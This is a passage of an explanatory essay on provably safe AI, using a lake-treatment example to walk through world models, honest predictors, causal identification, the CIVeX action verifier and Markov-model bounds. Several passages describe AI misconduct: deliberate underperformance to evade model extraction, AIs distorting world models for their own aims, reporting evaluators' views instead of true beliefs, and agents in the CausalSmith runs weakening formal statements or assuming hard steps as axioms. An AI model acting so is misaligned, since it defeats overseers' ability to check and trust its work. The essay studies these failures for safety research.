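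A language model can draft a world model as a probabilistic program, which is code that makes random choices. Each run produces one possible course of events, so running a lake program many times with the treatment switched on would give the share of summers in which the lake stays clear. Dalrymple and colleagues expect such programs to be readable, since language models learn from code that people wrote, but they see accuracy as the main difficulty. The world model would reach level 2 or 3 on their scale, possibly 4, depending on how thoroughly people audit it.

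*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, an essay defending the framework, warns against fully automating the modeling, because the model would then contain the AI's mistakes and any distortions that served the AI's own aims. It proposes that experts write the model while an AI suggests edits and looks for surprising consequences.

Another approach is to keep many candidate models and weight each one by how plausible it was beforehand and how well it predicts the data. The two phosphorus graphs predict the records equally well, so the records can't change their relative weights. If the experts start at even odds, they stay there, and the average chance of a clear summer is:

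0.5 × 0.825 + 0.5 × 0.90 = 0.8625

This is below 0.90, as is any average that gives the first graph some weight. The weights also show what further evidence would help, in this case evidence of when the managers took their samples.

Exact calculation soon becomes impossible as variables are added. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. Programs therefore work with a sample of models, and Dalrymple and colleagues describe methods whose results approach the exact answer with more computing time. But if none of the candidate models includes the rare snail, more computing time will not add it.

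### Is the world too complex to model?

Some critics doubt that any of these sources can produce a good enough model. The essay quotes Andrew Dickson, who argues that we can only prove things about severely simplified representations of the world. His example is the Perseverance mission to Mars, in which engineers verified the lander's software but could prove nothing about the physical landing. A physical model would also need detailed measurements of the starting conditions.

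One reply is that a model can be accurate without being exact. The essay argues that we could show a virus can't infect people without simulating a human body, by checking each viral protein against each protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair lets the virus in. This test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, but it errs on the safe side. Similarly, the lake model could rule out direct poisoning without predicting how many trout will be alive in August. The dose and the volume of water limit how much aluminium the treatment can add, so it would be enough to show that this maximum is safe.

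According to the essay, the approach works well for systems with well-understood science and no chaotic dynamics, but poorly for the behaviour of individual people. A lake falls in between. The ceiling on added aluminium is easy to defend, but the chance of a bloom is harder to estimate because it depends on weather, sediment and living things.

The other reply is the earlier argument that accurate models must be possible if an AI can reliably carry out dangerous plans. Several theorems help test this argument.

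### What a competent agent must know

Richens and Everitt proved that an agent's choices can reveal the causes of the outcome it cares about. Their proof works by gradually changing the conditions and finding where the agent's best choice switches. Suppose a forecaster must announce "clear" or "bloom" for an untreated lake and scores a point for being right. If dry winters have probability d, the chance of a clear summer is 0.80d + 0.30(1 − d). This equals one half when d is 0.4, so a perfect forecaster switches from "bloom" to "clear" as d rises past 0.4. An observer who sees the switch learns something about the forecaster's probabilities, and enough switches under different conditions reveal the whole model.

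If the agent is imperfect, errors in the recovered model grow roughly in proportion to how far the agent falls short of optimal, and weak causal links can be missing from it. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't affect the outcome through the environment, such as forecasts, so it doesn't apply to an AI that treats the lake.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, cover agents that act. They suppose that the agent can see the whole state of its world, that the rules never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent has to choose between two goals, for example making an action lead to a certain result at most k times in n attempts, or more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier one, so the value of k at which it switches reveals the probability of the result. If P is the true probability, n is the largest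 number of steps in the goals it can handle, and its success rate is never more than a fraction δ below the best possible, the error in the recovered probability is at most:

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If n is 101 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.07 for the 0.70 chance of a clear summer after a wet winter. For the 0.02 chance of a fish kill, the error is at most 0.021, so the chance could be zero in the agent's model. Guaranteeing an error below 0.005 for the fish kill would take goals of about 1,750 steps. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an imperfect agent need not learn rare events, but those are often the ones that matter for safety. They also prove that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a world model.

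*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes some of these assumptions. The agent may act partly at random, see only part of its world, and fail badly at some goals as long as it does well on average. The proof treats predictions as bets. Suppose one of two outcomes has probability 0.9. An agent whose success rate is within 5% of the best possible can bet on the less likely outcome at most 5.6% of the time. If the likelier outcome has probability only 0.6, the limit is 15%. A competent agent must therefore distinguish between situations that call for clearly different bets.

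When part of the world is hidden, what we observe doesn't reveal the hidden rules, because different rules can produce the same observations. In *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets*, Goyal and Yadav recover a model of what the agent will observe, but they assume that someone can keep resetting the system and trying again, which is impossible with a lake. Nayebi shows that even a perfect model of what each action leads to doesn't generally answer counterfactual questions.

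### Whether that model covers side effects, and whether anyone could read it

These theorems support part of the reply from dangerous plans. An AI that reliably achieves long and varied goals must hold accurate information about whatever those goals depend on. In principle, people could extract this information by watching the AI's choices, without looking inside the network. However, the theorems assume a limit on how far the AI falls short of the best possible results on the test goals, at least on average. An AI with something to hide might break this assumption by failing on purpose.

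In the November 2026 essay *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, Nayebi stresses that an agent can be competent without making distinctions that its goals never test. It may therefore miss side effects. An AI judged only on chlorophyll has to keep track of phosphorus but not of the snail, so it could keep the lake clear for decades and wipe out the snail without ever having represented it. If the AI also had to succeed at goals about snails, fish and drinking water, it would need information about those too, so developers should include such goals in its training and tests.

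The extracted model might also be unreadable. If 20 yes-or-no variables describe the lake, it has about a million possible states, and a full table of the chances of moving between states has about a trillion entries for each action. Richens and colleagues point out that such a table generally doesn't show which of two variables affects the other within the same time step. A reviewer who wanted to know whether phosphorus affects algae or the reverse would face the same problem as the two experts.

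The reply from dangerous plans therefore shows at most that it is possible to accurately model what the AI can reliably control. A certificate also needs a model of what the AI might damage by accident, in a form that people can check.

### Asking the AI what it predicts

Instead of extracting a model, people could ask the AI directly how likely the treatment is to kill fish, but this helps only if the AI answers honestly.

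*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for trusting such an answer. The training data must keep claims separate from facts. If a manager wrote that the salts are harmless, the data record only that the manager wrote this, and the predictor has to judge whether it is true. Training must push the predictor towards the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and the data. It must never reward the predictor for what happens after people act on its answers, since that could teach it to steer events. The predictor also serves as its own guardrail by estimating the risk of harm from each proposed answer or action, and a surrounding program blocks any whose estimated risk is too high.

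The safety argument compares predictors that do about equally well in training. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any such group, and let C be the factor by which training could accidentally raise that share. Then:

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a million and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a thousand. Bengio and colleagues argue that both numbers should be small but don't measure either. They expect dangerous predictors to be rare because serious harm would require a predictor to underestimate risks in a coordinated way across many questions.

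The lake doesn't fit that description, because one wrong answer about acidity could kill the fish. Bengio and colleagues exclude honest mistakes that come from too little data or computing power, and they leave open whether even an ideal predictor would have enough data to recognise a hazard. They also list requirements for a method of separating claims from facts, but don't yet have a finished algorithm.

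Forecasts can affect what they forecast. If a forecast of a bloom is published, the managers may add salts and prevent it. Bengio and colleagues treat publishing a forecast as an intervention, so the predictor can estimate what would follow from each possible forecast. The surrounding program, whose rules people can audit, then selects which one to publish.

A harder objection is that nobody can check the answers that matter most. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) compares an AI that reports its own best guess with one that reports what its evaluators would conclude. Where the evaluators are right, the two give the same answers and earn the same rewards. If the evaluators make no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that judges only behaviour may produce either AI. If they make mistakes in training that an AI can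 learn to predict, a fully capable AI will report the evaluators' conclusions instead of its own best guess.

At the lake, the two AIs would agree about any effect that scientists have measured. They could disagree about an effect on insects that nobody has sampled, which is the kind of effect people would want to ask an AI about.

Friedl and colleagues say that their results also apply to the kind of predictor Bengio's group proposes. This doesn't contradict the group's work, because Friedl and colleagues rule out certainty, while Bengio and colleagues argue for a low probability. Bengio and colleagues try to break the tie between the two AIs by training the predictor to explain what people write in terms of what is true. They assume that facts will usually explain the data better than imitation, and acknowledge that this needs testing.

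A modeller can use an untested AI's warnings more safely than its reassurances. If the AI suggests that the salts might harm insects the fish eat, the modeller can add an arrow for that effect and have someone take samples. If it estimates a negligible chance that the treatment will harm the fish, that estimate alone doesn't justify leaving out the arrow from acidity to gills.

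## Proving the effect of a single action

Once reviewers have accepted a causal graph, they can check a claim about one action. They write the claim as a query, check that the query is identifiable, estimate its value from data, subtract a margin for sampling error, and compare the result with the required threshold. They check identifiability before estimating because more data can't correct a formula for the wrong quantity.

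For the lake, the query is P(clear | do(A=1)), the threshold is 0.90, and the graph is the one where winter affects both treatment and blooms.

### Removing the do

The query contains a do, but the records show only what happened when managers made their own choices. An identification proof rewrites the query until no do is left. With w standing for the kind of winter, the proof for the lake has three lines:

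P(clear | do(A=1)) = Σ_w P(clear | do(A=1), w) × P(w | do(A=1))

= Σ_w P(clear | do(A=1), w) × P(w)

= Σ_w P(clear | A=1, w) × P(w)

The first line splits the probability by winter, which is always allowed. The next holds because treating in spring doesn't change the winter before it. The last holds because, among years with the same kind of winter, only the treatment links the managers' decision to the summer. Every term in the last line is in the records, and the sum is the 0.825 found earlier, so the plan to treat every year fails.

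This is back-door adjustment. A back-door path runs from the action to the outcome but starts with an arrow into the action, as A ← W → Y does. As *Finding and Listing Front-door Adjustment Sets* (2022) states the rule, if the action affects none of the variables Z and together they block every back-door path, then:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_z P(y | a, z) × P(z)

Holding a confounder fixed blocks a path that runs through it, but holding fixed a variable with two arrows pointing into it opens a path between its causes. Rainfall and fertiliser use were related only among years with high phosphorus, so adjusting for phosphorus would create a false link between them. In *Causality and Semantic Separation*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a proof checker to show that d-separation, the standard graph test for blocked paths, identifies exactly which variables can carry influence to which others.

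Adjusting for more variables is therefore not always safer. In the earlier graph where treatment lowers phosphorus, adjusting for phosphorus would give 0.825 instead of the correct 0.90.

The rewriting steps come from the do-calculus, a set of three rules for dropping an observation, dropping an action, or exchanging one for the other. Each rule has a condition that a computer can check on the graph. According to *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019), the rules are complete, meaning that if no sequence of them removes the do-operator, nobody can compute the effect from observational data and the graph alone.

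A verifier can therefore search for a proof mechanically. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that does this for formulas written by language models. On answers from one small model, exact comparison with a reference formula accepted 58%, a language model judge accepted 80%, and the program accepted 94%. Most of the answers that exact comparison rejected were correct but written differently from the reference.

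The underlying theorems can be machine-checked too. *CausalSmith* (Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes a library of 8,179 definitions and theorems in Lean that includes back-door adjustment and the other methods in this section. A checked proof can still mislead. In one of Tan and Syrgkanis's runs, an AI agent stated the difficult steps as axioms instead of proving them. In another, a model altered an assumption, so Lean verified a weaker statement than the accompanying paper claimed. Their system now compares each formal statement with the claim it should express, and reviewers of a certificate need to do the same.

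### Working around a hidden confounder

If nobody recorded the winters, the back-door formula is unusable. Front-door adjustment sometimes gets round this with a variable M that lies between the action and the outcome. It has three conditions:

- the action affects the outcome only through M
- no open back-door path connects the action to M
- holding the action fixed blocks every back-door path from M to the outcome

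The formula is then:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_m P(m | a) × Σ_a′ P(y | a′, m) × P(a′)

The first factor gives the effect of the action on M. The inner sum gives the effect of M on the outcome, adjusting for the action because the action is related to the hidden confounder.

Suppose the salts work only by sealing the lake bed, which then stops releasing phosphorus. Surveys found a seal in 90% of treated lakes and in 10% of untreated ones, where natural iron seals the bed. The table gives the chance of a clear summer in each case. Its figures are consistent with the original records.

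| | Sealed | Not sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 0.925 | 0.675 |
| Untreated | 0.794 | 0.356 |

Managers treated in half of the years, so the inner sum is the average of each column, 0.859 for a sealed bed and 0.516 for an unsealed one. The formula gives:

0.9 × 0.859 + 0.1 × 0.516 = 0.825

This answer is correct, although the calculation uses no data on the winters. But at a real lake, the salts also bind phosphorus in the open water, so part of their effect bypasses the seal. Floods after a wet winter might also bury the seal in silt, which would make the winter a confounder of A and M.

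*An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) reports that researchers have rarely used the front-door method, probably because its conditions are hard to meet. *Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (2025) mentions one of the few applications, which estimated how signing up for job training affects employment, with actual enrolment as M.

### Randomised trials

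A randomised trial removes the arrows into A, so the formula is simply:

P(y | do(a)) = P(y | a)

The analyst doesn't need to know what the confounders are. This formula doesn't work for an AI's logs, because logged actions usually follow an earlier policy instead of being randomly assigned, as *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) points out.

### Allowing for sampling error

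Until now, the frequencies in the lake table have stood for the true probabilities. With a limited number of records, a cautious verifier uses a lower confidence bound, calculated so that it exceeds the true value in at most 5% of samples. The bound is one-sided because only an overestimate can let a bad plan through. For a frequency p observed over n summers, a common approximation is:

lower bound = p − 1.645 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

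For treating after dry winters, p is 0.95 and n is 400. The other two rows combine the errors from several rows of the records.

| Claim | Estimate | Lower bound | Required | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear summer, treating every year | 0.825 | 0.786 | 0.90 | Fails |
| Clear summer, treating after a dry winter | 0.95 | 0.932 | 0.90 | Passes |
| Gain over no treatment, treating every year | 0.275 | 0.22 | 0.25 | Fails |

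The last claim passed earlier, when we treated the frequencies as exact. If the gain really is 0.275, certifying a gain of 0.25 would take about 4,800 recorded summers in the same proportions. More records are unlikely to make the first claim pass, because even an upper confidence bound on it is only 0.864.

Whether the treatment passes after dry winters also depends on the number of records. If the managers had treated after only 40 dry winters and 38 of the following summers had stayed clear, the estimate would still be 0.95. But the formula would give a lower bound of 0.893, and an exact calculation, which is better for small samples, would give about 0.85.

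### Bounds when nobody recorded the winters

Without the winters, a usable M or a trial, the effect is not identifiable, but the records still limit it. Managers treated in 500 of the 1,000 summers, and 450 of those stayed clear. What would have happened in the other 500 with treatment is unknown. Let q be the share of them that would have stayed clear. Then:

P(clear | do(A=1)) = 0.45 + 0.5q

Since q lies between 0 and 1, the answer lies between 0.45 and 0.95. The economist Charles Manski derived bounds of this kind in 1990, as *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) explains. They hold no matter how the managers chose. More records of the same kind would not narrow them, because their width, 0.5, is the share of summers without treatment.

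The same reasoning puts the chance of a clear summer without treatment between 0.20 and 0.70. The gain from treating is then between 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25 and 0.95 − 0.20 = 0.75, so the records can't show whether treatment helps. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that such bounds often include zero, and that an assumption about the direction of the effect can tighten them. If treatment never causes a bloom, the 40% of untreated summers that stayed clear would also have stayed clear with treatment. Then q is at least 0.40, and the lower bound on the chance of a clear summer with treatment rises from 0.45 to 0.65. Someone would have to defend that assumption from knowledge of the lake, because the records can't confirm it.

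### Narrowing the bounds with an assumption

Sensitivity analysis sets an explicit limit on how much hidden factors could matter. In *Simple yet Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding*, Peña (2021) asks the analyst for the lowest and highest chance of the outcome under any value of the hidden factors. Suppose lake scientists agree that a treated lake's chance of staying clear is at least 0.60 in the worst kind of year and at most 0.97 in the best. Then q lies between 0.60 and 0.97, and the answer lies between 0.75 and 0.935.

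Peña uses the same pair of limits for treated and untreated lakes, and the resulting range for the gain always includes zero. Separate limits for each group can exclude zero. If treated lakes have at least a 0.70 chance in any year and untreated lakes have at most a 0.80 chance, the gain is at least (0.45 + 0.35) − (0.20 + 0.40) = 0.20.

Another method, the marginal sensitivity model, uses a single number Λ to limit how far the hidden factor can shift the odds of treatment. *Doubly-Valid/Doubly-Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Inference with Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) uses this model. The managers treated in half of the years, so the overall odds are 1 to 1, and Λ = 4 allows odds between 1 to 4 and 4 to 1. Any kind of year can then be at most four times as common among the untreated summers as among the treated ones. Since 10% of treated summers had a bloom, at most 40% of the untreated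 ones would have had a bloom with treatment.

| Λ | Meaning | Chance of a clear summer if the AI always treats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No hidden confounding | 0.90 |
| 2 | Odds of treatment between 2 to 1 and 1 to 2 | 0.85 to 0.925 |
| 4 | Odds of treatment between 4 to 1 and 1 to 4 | 0.75 to 0.94 |
| No limit | Anything could be hidden | 0.45 to 0.95 |

The real winters correspond to Λ = 4, because managers treated after 80% of dry winters and 20% of wet ones. The range in that row contains the true value, 0.825.

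Sampling error aside, a reviewer who accepted Λ = 4 could approve the plan if the specification required only 0.75. With a requirement of 0.90, any Λ above 1 blocks approval, so a certificate would need a convincing argument that there is no hidden confounding. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) concedes that choosing such a number can itself count as an assumption. The certificate should therefore state Λ and who chose it, so that a lake manager who remembers the flooded road can object.

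### CIVeX and its four verdicts

Rovai (2026), in *CIVeX*, turns these steps into a program that checks each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The agent states the tool it wants to use, the variable it will set and to what value, the outcome it wants to improve, the expected cost, and whether anyone can undo the action. If CIVeX approves, it issues a certificate with seven fields:

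- the causal graph
- the assumptions
- the identification proof
- the estimated effect
- a one-sided lower confidence bound on the effect
- a digital fingerprint of the data, so that an auditor can tell if someone has changed them
- an upper bound on potential harm

CIVeX returns one of four verdicts. It returns "execute" if the effect is identifiable, the lower bound reaches the threshold and the declared cost is within its limit. It returns "reject" if the effect is identifiable but either test fails. If the effect isn't identifiable, it returns "experiment" when the action is low-cost and reversible, and "abstain" otherwise. After an experiment, the agent submits the action again with the new data.

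In Rovai's example, an agent wants to add an index to a database to make it faster. The graph shows two confounders, the number of queries and the number of writes, and the data include both. Back-door adjustment estimates a saving of 3.10 milliseconds with a lower bound of 2.85. The lower bound is above the threshold of zero and the cost is within its limit, so the verdict is "execute".

CIVeX compares acting with not acting, but the same rules work for the lake's absolute claim.

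| Proposal | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Treat after a dry winter | Lower bound 0.932 | Execute |
| Treat every year, winters recorded | Lower bound 0.786 | Reject |
| Treat every year, winters not recorded, treatment cheap and reversible | Not identifiable | Experiment |
| The same, but nobody can take the salts out again | Not identifiable | Abstain |

By definition, a certificate can use a sensitivity bound instead of an identification proof, but the program Rovai tested uses only back-door and front-door adjustment. When winters are unrecorded, it would abstain even if the specification required only 0.40, although the bounds above guarantee 0.45.

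### What the error bound covers

With the threshold set at zero, Rovai proves that:

P(CIVeX executes the action and the action is harmful) ≤ α

Here α is the error rate of the confidence bound, 0.05 in the example, and "harmful" means the true effect on the chosen outcome is below zero. CIVeX executes an action only if the lower bound is at least zero. If it executes a harmful action, the lower bound must be above the true effect, which happens with probability at most α.

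The proof has four assumptions. Treating one case must not affect another, an assumption that would fail if treated water flowed from one recorded lake into another. The data must include both treated and untreated cases for every combination of the variables used for adjustment. The estimate and its confidence bound must be statistically valid. Finally, the graph must be correct, which CIVeX doesn't check.

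The bound limits how often a proposal is both harmful and executed, not the share of executed actions that are harmful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 900 are very slightly harmful and 100 are helpful. With α at 0.05, about 45 harmful proposals could pass. If scarce data let only 45 helpful ones pass, half of the executed actions would be harmful, and the bound would still hold. Rovai acknowledges this distinction but elsewhere describes the result as a limit on errors per executed action, which doesn't follow from the proof.

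### The benchmark

Rovai tested CIVeX on 1,890 synthetic cases involving six kinds of computer operation, such as restarting a service or deleting old logs. Each kind helped in about half of its cases and did harm in the rest, so a method couldn't succeed by looking at the operation's name alone. In 1,050 cases, any hidden confounding was mild. In the other 840, Rovai made it strong enough to reverse the apparent effect of the action.

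A method gained points for executing helpful actions and refusing harmful ones. It lost points for executing harmful actions and lost fewer for refusing helpful ones. The table gives the average score, followed in brackets by the percentage of cases in which the method executed a harmful action.

| Method | Mild confounding | Strong confounding |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge of the effects | 2.90 (0%) | 2.76 (0%) |
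| Simple policy filter | 2.90 (0%) | −0.27 (28.3%) |
| CIVeX | 2.29 (0%) | 2.23 (0%) |
| CIVeX without experiments | 2.04 (0%) | 0.99 (0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, reasoning first | 2.28 (0.2%) | 1.65 (0%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning first | 2.08 (2.3%) | 1.82 (1.0%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-word verdict | 1.87 (5.7%) | 1.57 (10.2%) |
| Never acting | 1.43 (0%) | 0.99 (0%) |

Under mild confounding, the policy filter, which relies on the association in the records, scored 2.90 and CIVeX scored 2.29. Mild confounding didn't reverse the apparent effects, so the filter was right every time, while CIVeX often refused helpful actions. In a separate test, the filter's rate of harmful executions rose from 0% to 45.6% as confounding grew stronger. The filter would be the better choice for someone who could rule out strong hidden confounding, but that is hard to do because hidden confounders are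 missing from the records.

Under strong confounding, the whole gain over never acting came from experiments. Without them, CIVeX scored 0.99, the same as a method that never acts. The experiments were also idealised, because whenever CIVeX called for one, the benchmark supplied data from the same system with the action assigned at random. Rovai acknowledges that this leaves out the realistic drawbacks of experimenting. A trial at the lake, for example, would take at least a summer and might kill fish.

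No harmful actions were executed in 1,890 cases. If the cases are independent, a standard rule puts the true rate of harmful actions below 0.16% with 95% confidence. But Rovai generated the cases in seven batches, and seven batches without a harmful action are compatible with harmful actions in up to 43% of new batches. Rovai recommends using the 43% figure when generalising from the results.

Rovai also tested CIVeX with altered graphs, but only by marking recorded confounders as hidden, which makes the program more cautious. These tests don't cover the more dangerous mistake of leaving a real hidden confounder out of the graph.

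Another test used 7,470 cases that combined real data about infants with simulated outcomes. CIVeX wrongly acted in 10 of them, compared with 487 for a method that always acted. The experiments were again idealised, since the program looked up the simulated true effect.

### Language models as judges

The language models received the same graph as CIVeX and a data summary that included the adjusted estimate and its confidence interval. When Opus could reason before answering, it almost matched CIVeX under mild confounding. Under strong confounding it executed no harmful actions, but it abstained in many cases that CIVeX resolved by experiment. Rovai claims in the abstract that, apart from the method with perfect knowledge, only CIVeX beat never acting under strong confounding while executing no harmful actions. Opus also did both, although Rovai ran it on only five of the seven batches.

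Newer models are better at this kind of question. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) lets models request data and run simulated experiments before making causal decisions. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right on 94% of the main set of tasks, compared with 96% for a classical algorithm designed for such questions. Models did worse when they had to work out what to test. Given 15 experiments to repair a failing production system, GPT-6 Astra found a working fix 53% of the time. A simple procedure that ranked the controls by their correlation with the outcome and then tested them found one 51% of the time.

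Language models can also choose the right method but get the details wrong. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) tested GPT-5.3, an older model, on 174 causal questions, mostly from published research. The model named the right general method for 81% of the questions but got every part of the specification right for only 38%. Some errors only mislabelled the quantity being estimated, but others would matter for a certificate. In 42 cases the model left out variables it needed to adjust for, and in 24 it mistook an observational study for a randomised trial. It seems sensible to let a language model propose the adjustment and have a program check it against the graph.

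### One outcome and a declared cost

CIVeX estimates the effect on a single outcome and relies on the agent's own figure for the cost. The field for potential harm doesn't cover other outcomes. In the database example, it contains only the declared cost of adding the index, 0.05, so nothing in the check would reveal that the index slows down another service. In the lake example, CIVeX would approve treatment after a dry winter without checking the effect on the fish.

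Chen and colleagues found that the models they tested did worst on decisions that had to improve one outcome without harming a protected one. An obvious way for a verifier to check for such harm is to repeat the five steps for each protected outcome, using an upper confidence bound instead of a lower one. This needs more data, because serious side effects tend to be rare. Suppose the fish-kill risks after dry winters came from the same records, with 8 kills in 400 treated summers and 1 in 100 untreated ones. The estimated rise in risk is 0.01, within the limit of 0.015, but its upper bound is roughly 0.03, so the verifier could confirm the claim about blooms but not the one about fish.

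The error rates add up, as the limits on listed harms did, so keeping the total chance of a wrong pass to 5% would mean allowing each of the two claims an error rate of 2.5%. The bloom claim would still pass, since its lower bound would fall only from 0.932 to 0.929, but the fish claim would need even more records.

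## Proving a bound for a plan of many steps

Treating the lake in spring is a single action, but an AI that looks after the lake all summer takes many, and what it does in July depends on what happened in June. A proof about such a plan has to cover every course of events the plan could lead to.

The usual model for a plan of many steps is a Markov decision process. It consists of states, actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The probabilities can depend only on the current state and action, not on how the system got there. If a lake that has been greenish for two months is more likely to bloom than one that has just turned greenish, the model needs a separate state for each.

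### A summer with three states

Suppose the AI treats the lake after a dry winter and then checks it once a month. At each check, the lake has low chlorophyll, raised chlorophyll that is still below the bloom threshold, or a bloom. When chlorophyll is raised, the AI can wait or run mixers, which push the algae down into darker water. The mixers add no salts, so they don't count as a second treatment. One bloom is enough to make the claim false, so the model never leaves the bloom state.

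| State | Action | Next month: low | Next month: raised | Next month: bloom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wait | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Raised | Wait | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| Raised | Run mixers | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Each row has to give the chances when somebody imposes the action, so each needs an identification proof of its own.

Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a policy is to satisfy a claim in temporal logic. For the bloom claim, it works backwards from the end of September. With one month to go, a lake with low chlorophyll can't reach a bloom in time, so its chance of success is 1. If chlorophyll is raised and the AI waits, the chance is 0.60 + 0.25 = 0.85. With two months to go, the chances are:

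low: 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.985

raised: 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.85 = 0.8125

Each step uses only the results of the step before.

| Months to go | Low, AI always waits | Raised, AI always waits | Low, AI uses mixers | Raised, AI uses mixers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.85 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.985 | 0.813 | 0.995 | 0.938 |
| 3 | 0.968 | 0.794 | 0.989 | 0.931 |
| 4 | 0.950 | 0.779 | 0.983 | 0.925 |

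The lake starts at the end of May with low chlorophyll and four months remaining. Waiting gives 0.95, the figure in the lake records, and running the mixers raises it to 0.983. Both policies meet the required 0.90. If the managers controlled the mixers and had made no promises about them, a cautious verifier would assume the worse action in each state and report 0.95.

A computer can do the same for 52 weekly steps or for many more states, although the work grows quickly with the number of variables. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) proposes that language models write such models in PRISM, a formal modelling language, for a model checker such as Storm to analyse. The language model would then revise the PRISM model in response to any counterexamples. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not present a working system.

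### When the chances are ranges

Nobody knows the exact chance of a bloom next month. If the lake's records support only ranges for such probabilities, the model becomes an interval Markov decision process.

| State | Action | Next month: low | Next month: raised | Next month: bloom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Wait | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.05 to 0.15 | 0 |
| Raised | Wait | 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
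| Raised | Run mixers | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.35 | 0 to 0.10 |

The calculation still runs backwards, but at each step the verifier uses the least favourable probabilities that add up to 1. If the lake is in the raised state and the AI waits, these are the highest chance of a bloom (0.25), the lowest chance of recovery (0.50), and the remaining 0.25 for staying raised. Over four months, the guaranteed chance of success falls to 0.881 for waiting and 0.950 for the mixers, so the verifier can now approve only the mixers.

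Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026), in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*, obtain such ranges from recorded sequences of states and actions. They calculate a confidence interval for each chance and divide the permitted error equally among the intervals, so that they can have, say, 95% confidence that every interval contains the true value. The three-state model has eight uncertain chances. By a standard approximation, getting ranges as narrow as those for waiting in the raised state would take about 180 recorded months of waiting in that state. A larger model has more chances to divide the same permitted error among, so every range is wider.

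The verifier may use different values from the same range each month, even if the real chance never changes. This can make the bound too pessimistic but never too optimistic. In the lake example, the worst values are the same every month, so the outcome for a real lake could be as bad as the bound.

### Certificates that are hard to find and easy to check

One way to prove a bound is to check every state. Another is to find a score that measures how close the system is to an unsafe state, and show that the score can't get much worse.

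The earlier three-band model of buffering could not show that even two loads of salts were safe for a lake with 5 or more units, although each load uses up only one unit and the fish are in danger only at 0. Here the score is the buffering left minus the number of loads still to come. A lake with 5 units and four planned loads starts with a score of 1. Each load lowers both the buffering and the number of loads still to come by one, so the score stays at 1. The number of loads still to come can't be negative, so the buffering never falls below 1. This proves that all four loads are safe without listing the states along the way.

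Such a score is called a barrier function. It separates the states the system can reach from the dangerous ones, and it also works for quantities that change continuously, where listing every state is impossible.

For random systems, the corresponding tool is a supermartingale, a quantity that doesn't rise on average from one step to the next. The lake needs a slightly looser version, because a lake left for long enough will eventually bloom. Give low chlorophyll a score of 0, raised chlorophyll 0.12 and a bloom 1. Using the mixers and the least favourable values in the ranges, the average score a month later is:

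from low: 0.15 × 0.12 = 0.018

from raised: 0.30 × 0.12 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.136

The average score rises by 0.018 in a month from the low state and by 0.016 from the raised state. After a bloom, the score stays at 1. The average score therefore rises by at most 0.018 a month, and after four months it is at most 0.072. Since a bloom scores 1 and no score is negative, the chance of a bloom can't exceed the average score, so the lake stays clear over the four months with probability at least 0.928.

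This bound is weaker than the 0.950 from the full calculation, but still above 0.90. A reviewer has to check only three states, however many months the plan lasts, and doesn't need to know where 0.12 came from. As Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a good score is much harder to find than to recognise. Researchers now train neural networks to act as the score function. According to Delgrange, current methods for this, and for blocking unsafe actions during training, either assume an accurate model of the relevant dynamics or don't scale to large problems.

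### Asking what another policy would have done

The logic of Kazemi and Paoletti, which supplied the notation for the bloom claim, can also express questions about the past. For example, if chlorophyll was elevated in July, the AI waited, and the lake bloomed in August, would running the mixers have prevented the bloom?

In 1,000 such Julys, the original table gives 150 blooms if the AI waits and 50 if it runs the mixers. The 50 Julys with blooms despite the mixers may all be among the 150 with blooms if the AI waits, or none of them may be. The mixers would therefore have prevented between 100 and 150 of the 150 blooms, so the answer is between 0.67 and 1. More records would not narrow this range, for the same reason that they could not show how many fish kills the treatment causes.

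Kazemi and Paoletti get a single answer by assuming one form of causal model, Gumbel-max, and simulating it many times. Lally and colleagues instead calculate bounds that hold for every causal model that fits the data and satisfies two weaker assumptions. One is that observing an outcome can't make it less likely in the imagined alternative. At the lake, the chance of a bloom with the mixers would then be at least 0.05, so the answer lies between 0.67 and 0.95.

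An experiment in a simulated grid world measured the effect of each kind of uncertainty. It used records from a poor policy to evaluate a good one whose true average score was 333.

| What the analyst has | Average lower bound | Average upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 recorded paths | 183 | 398 |
| 1,000,000 recorded paths | 241 | 389 |
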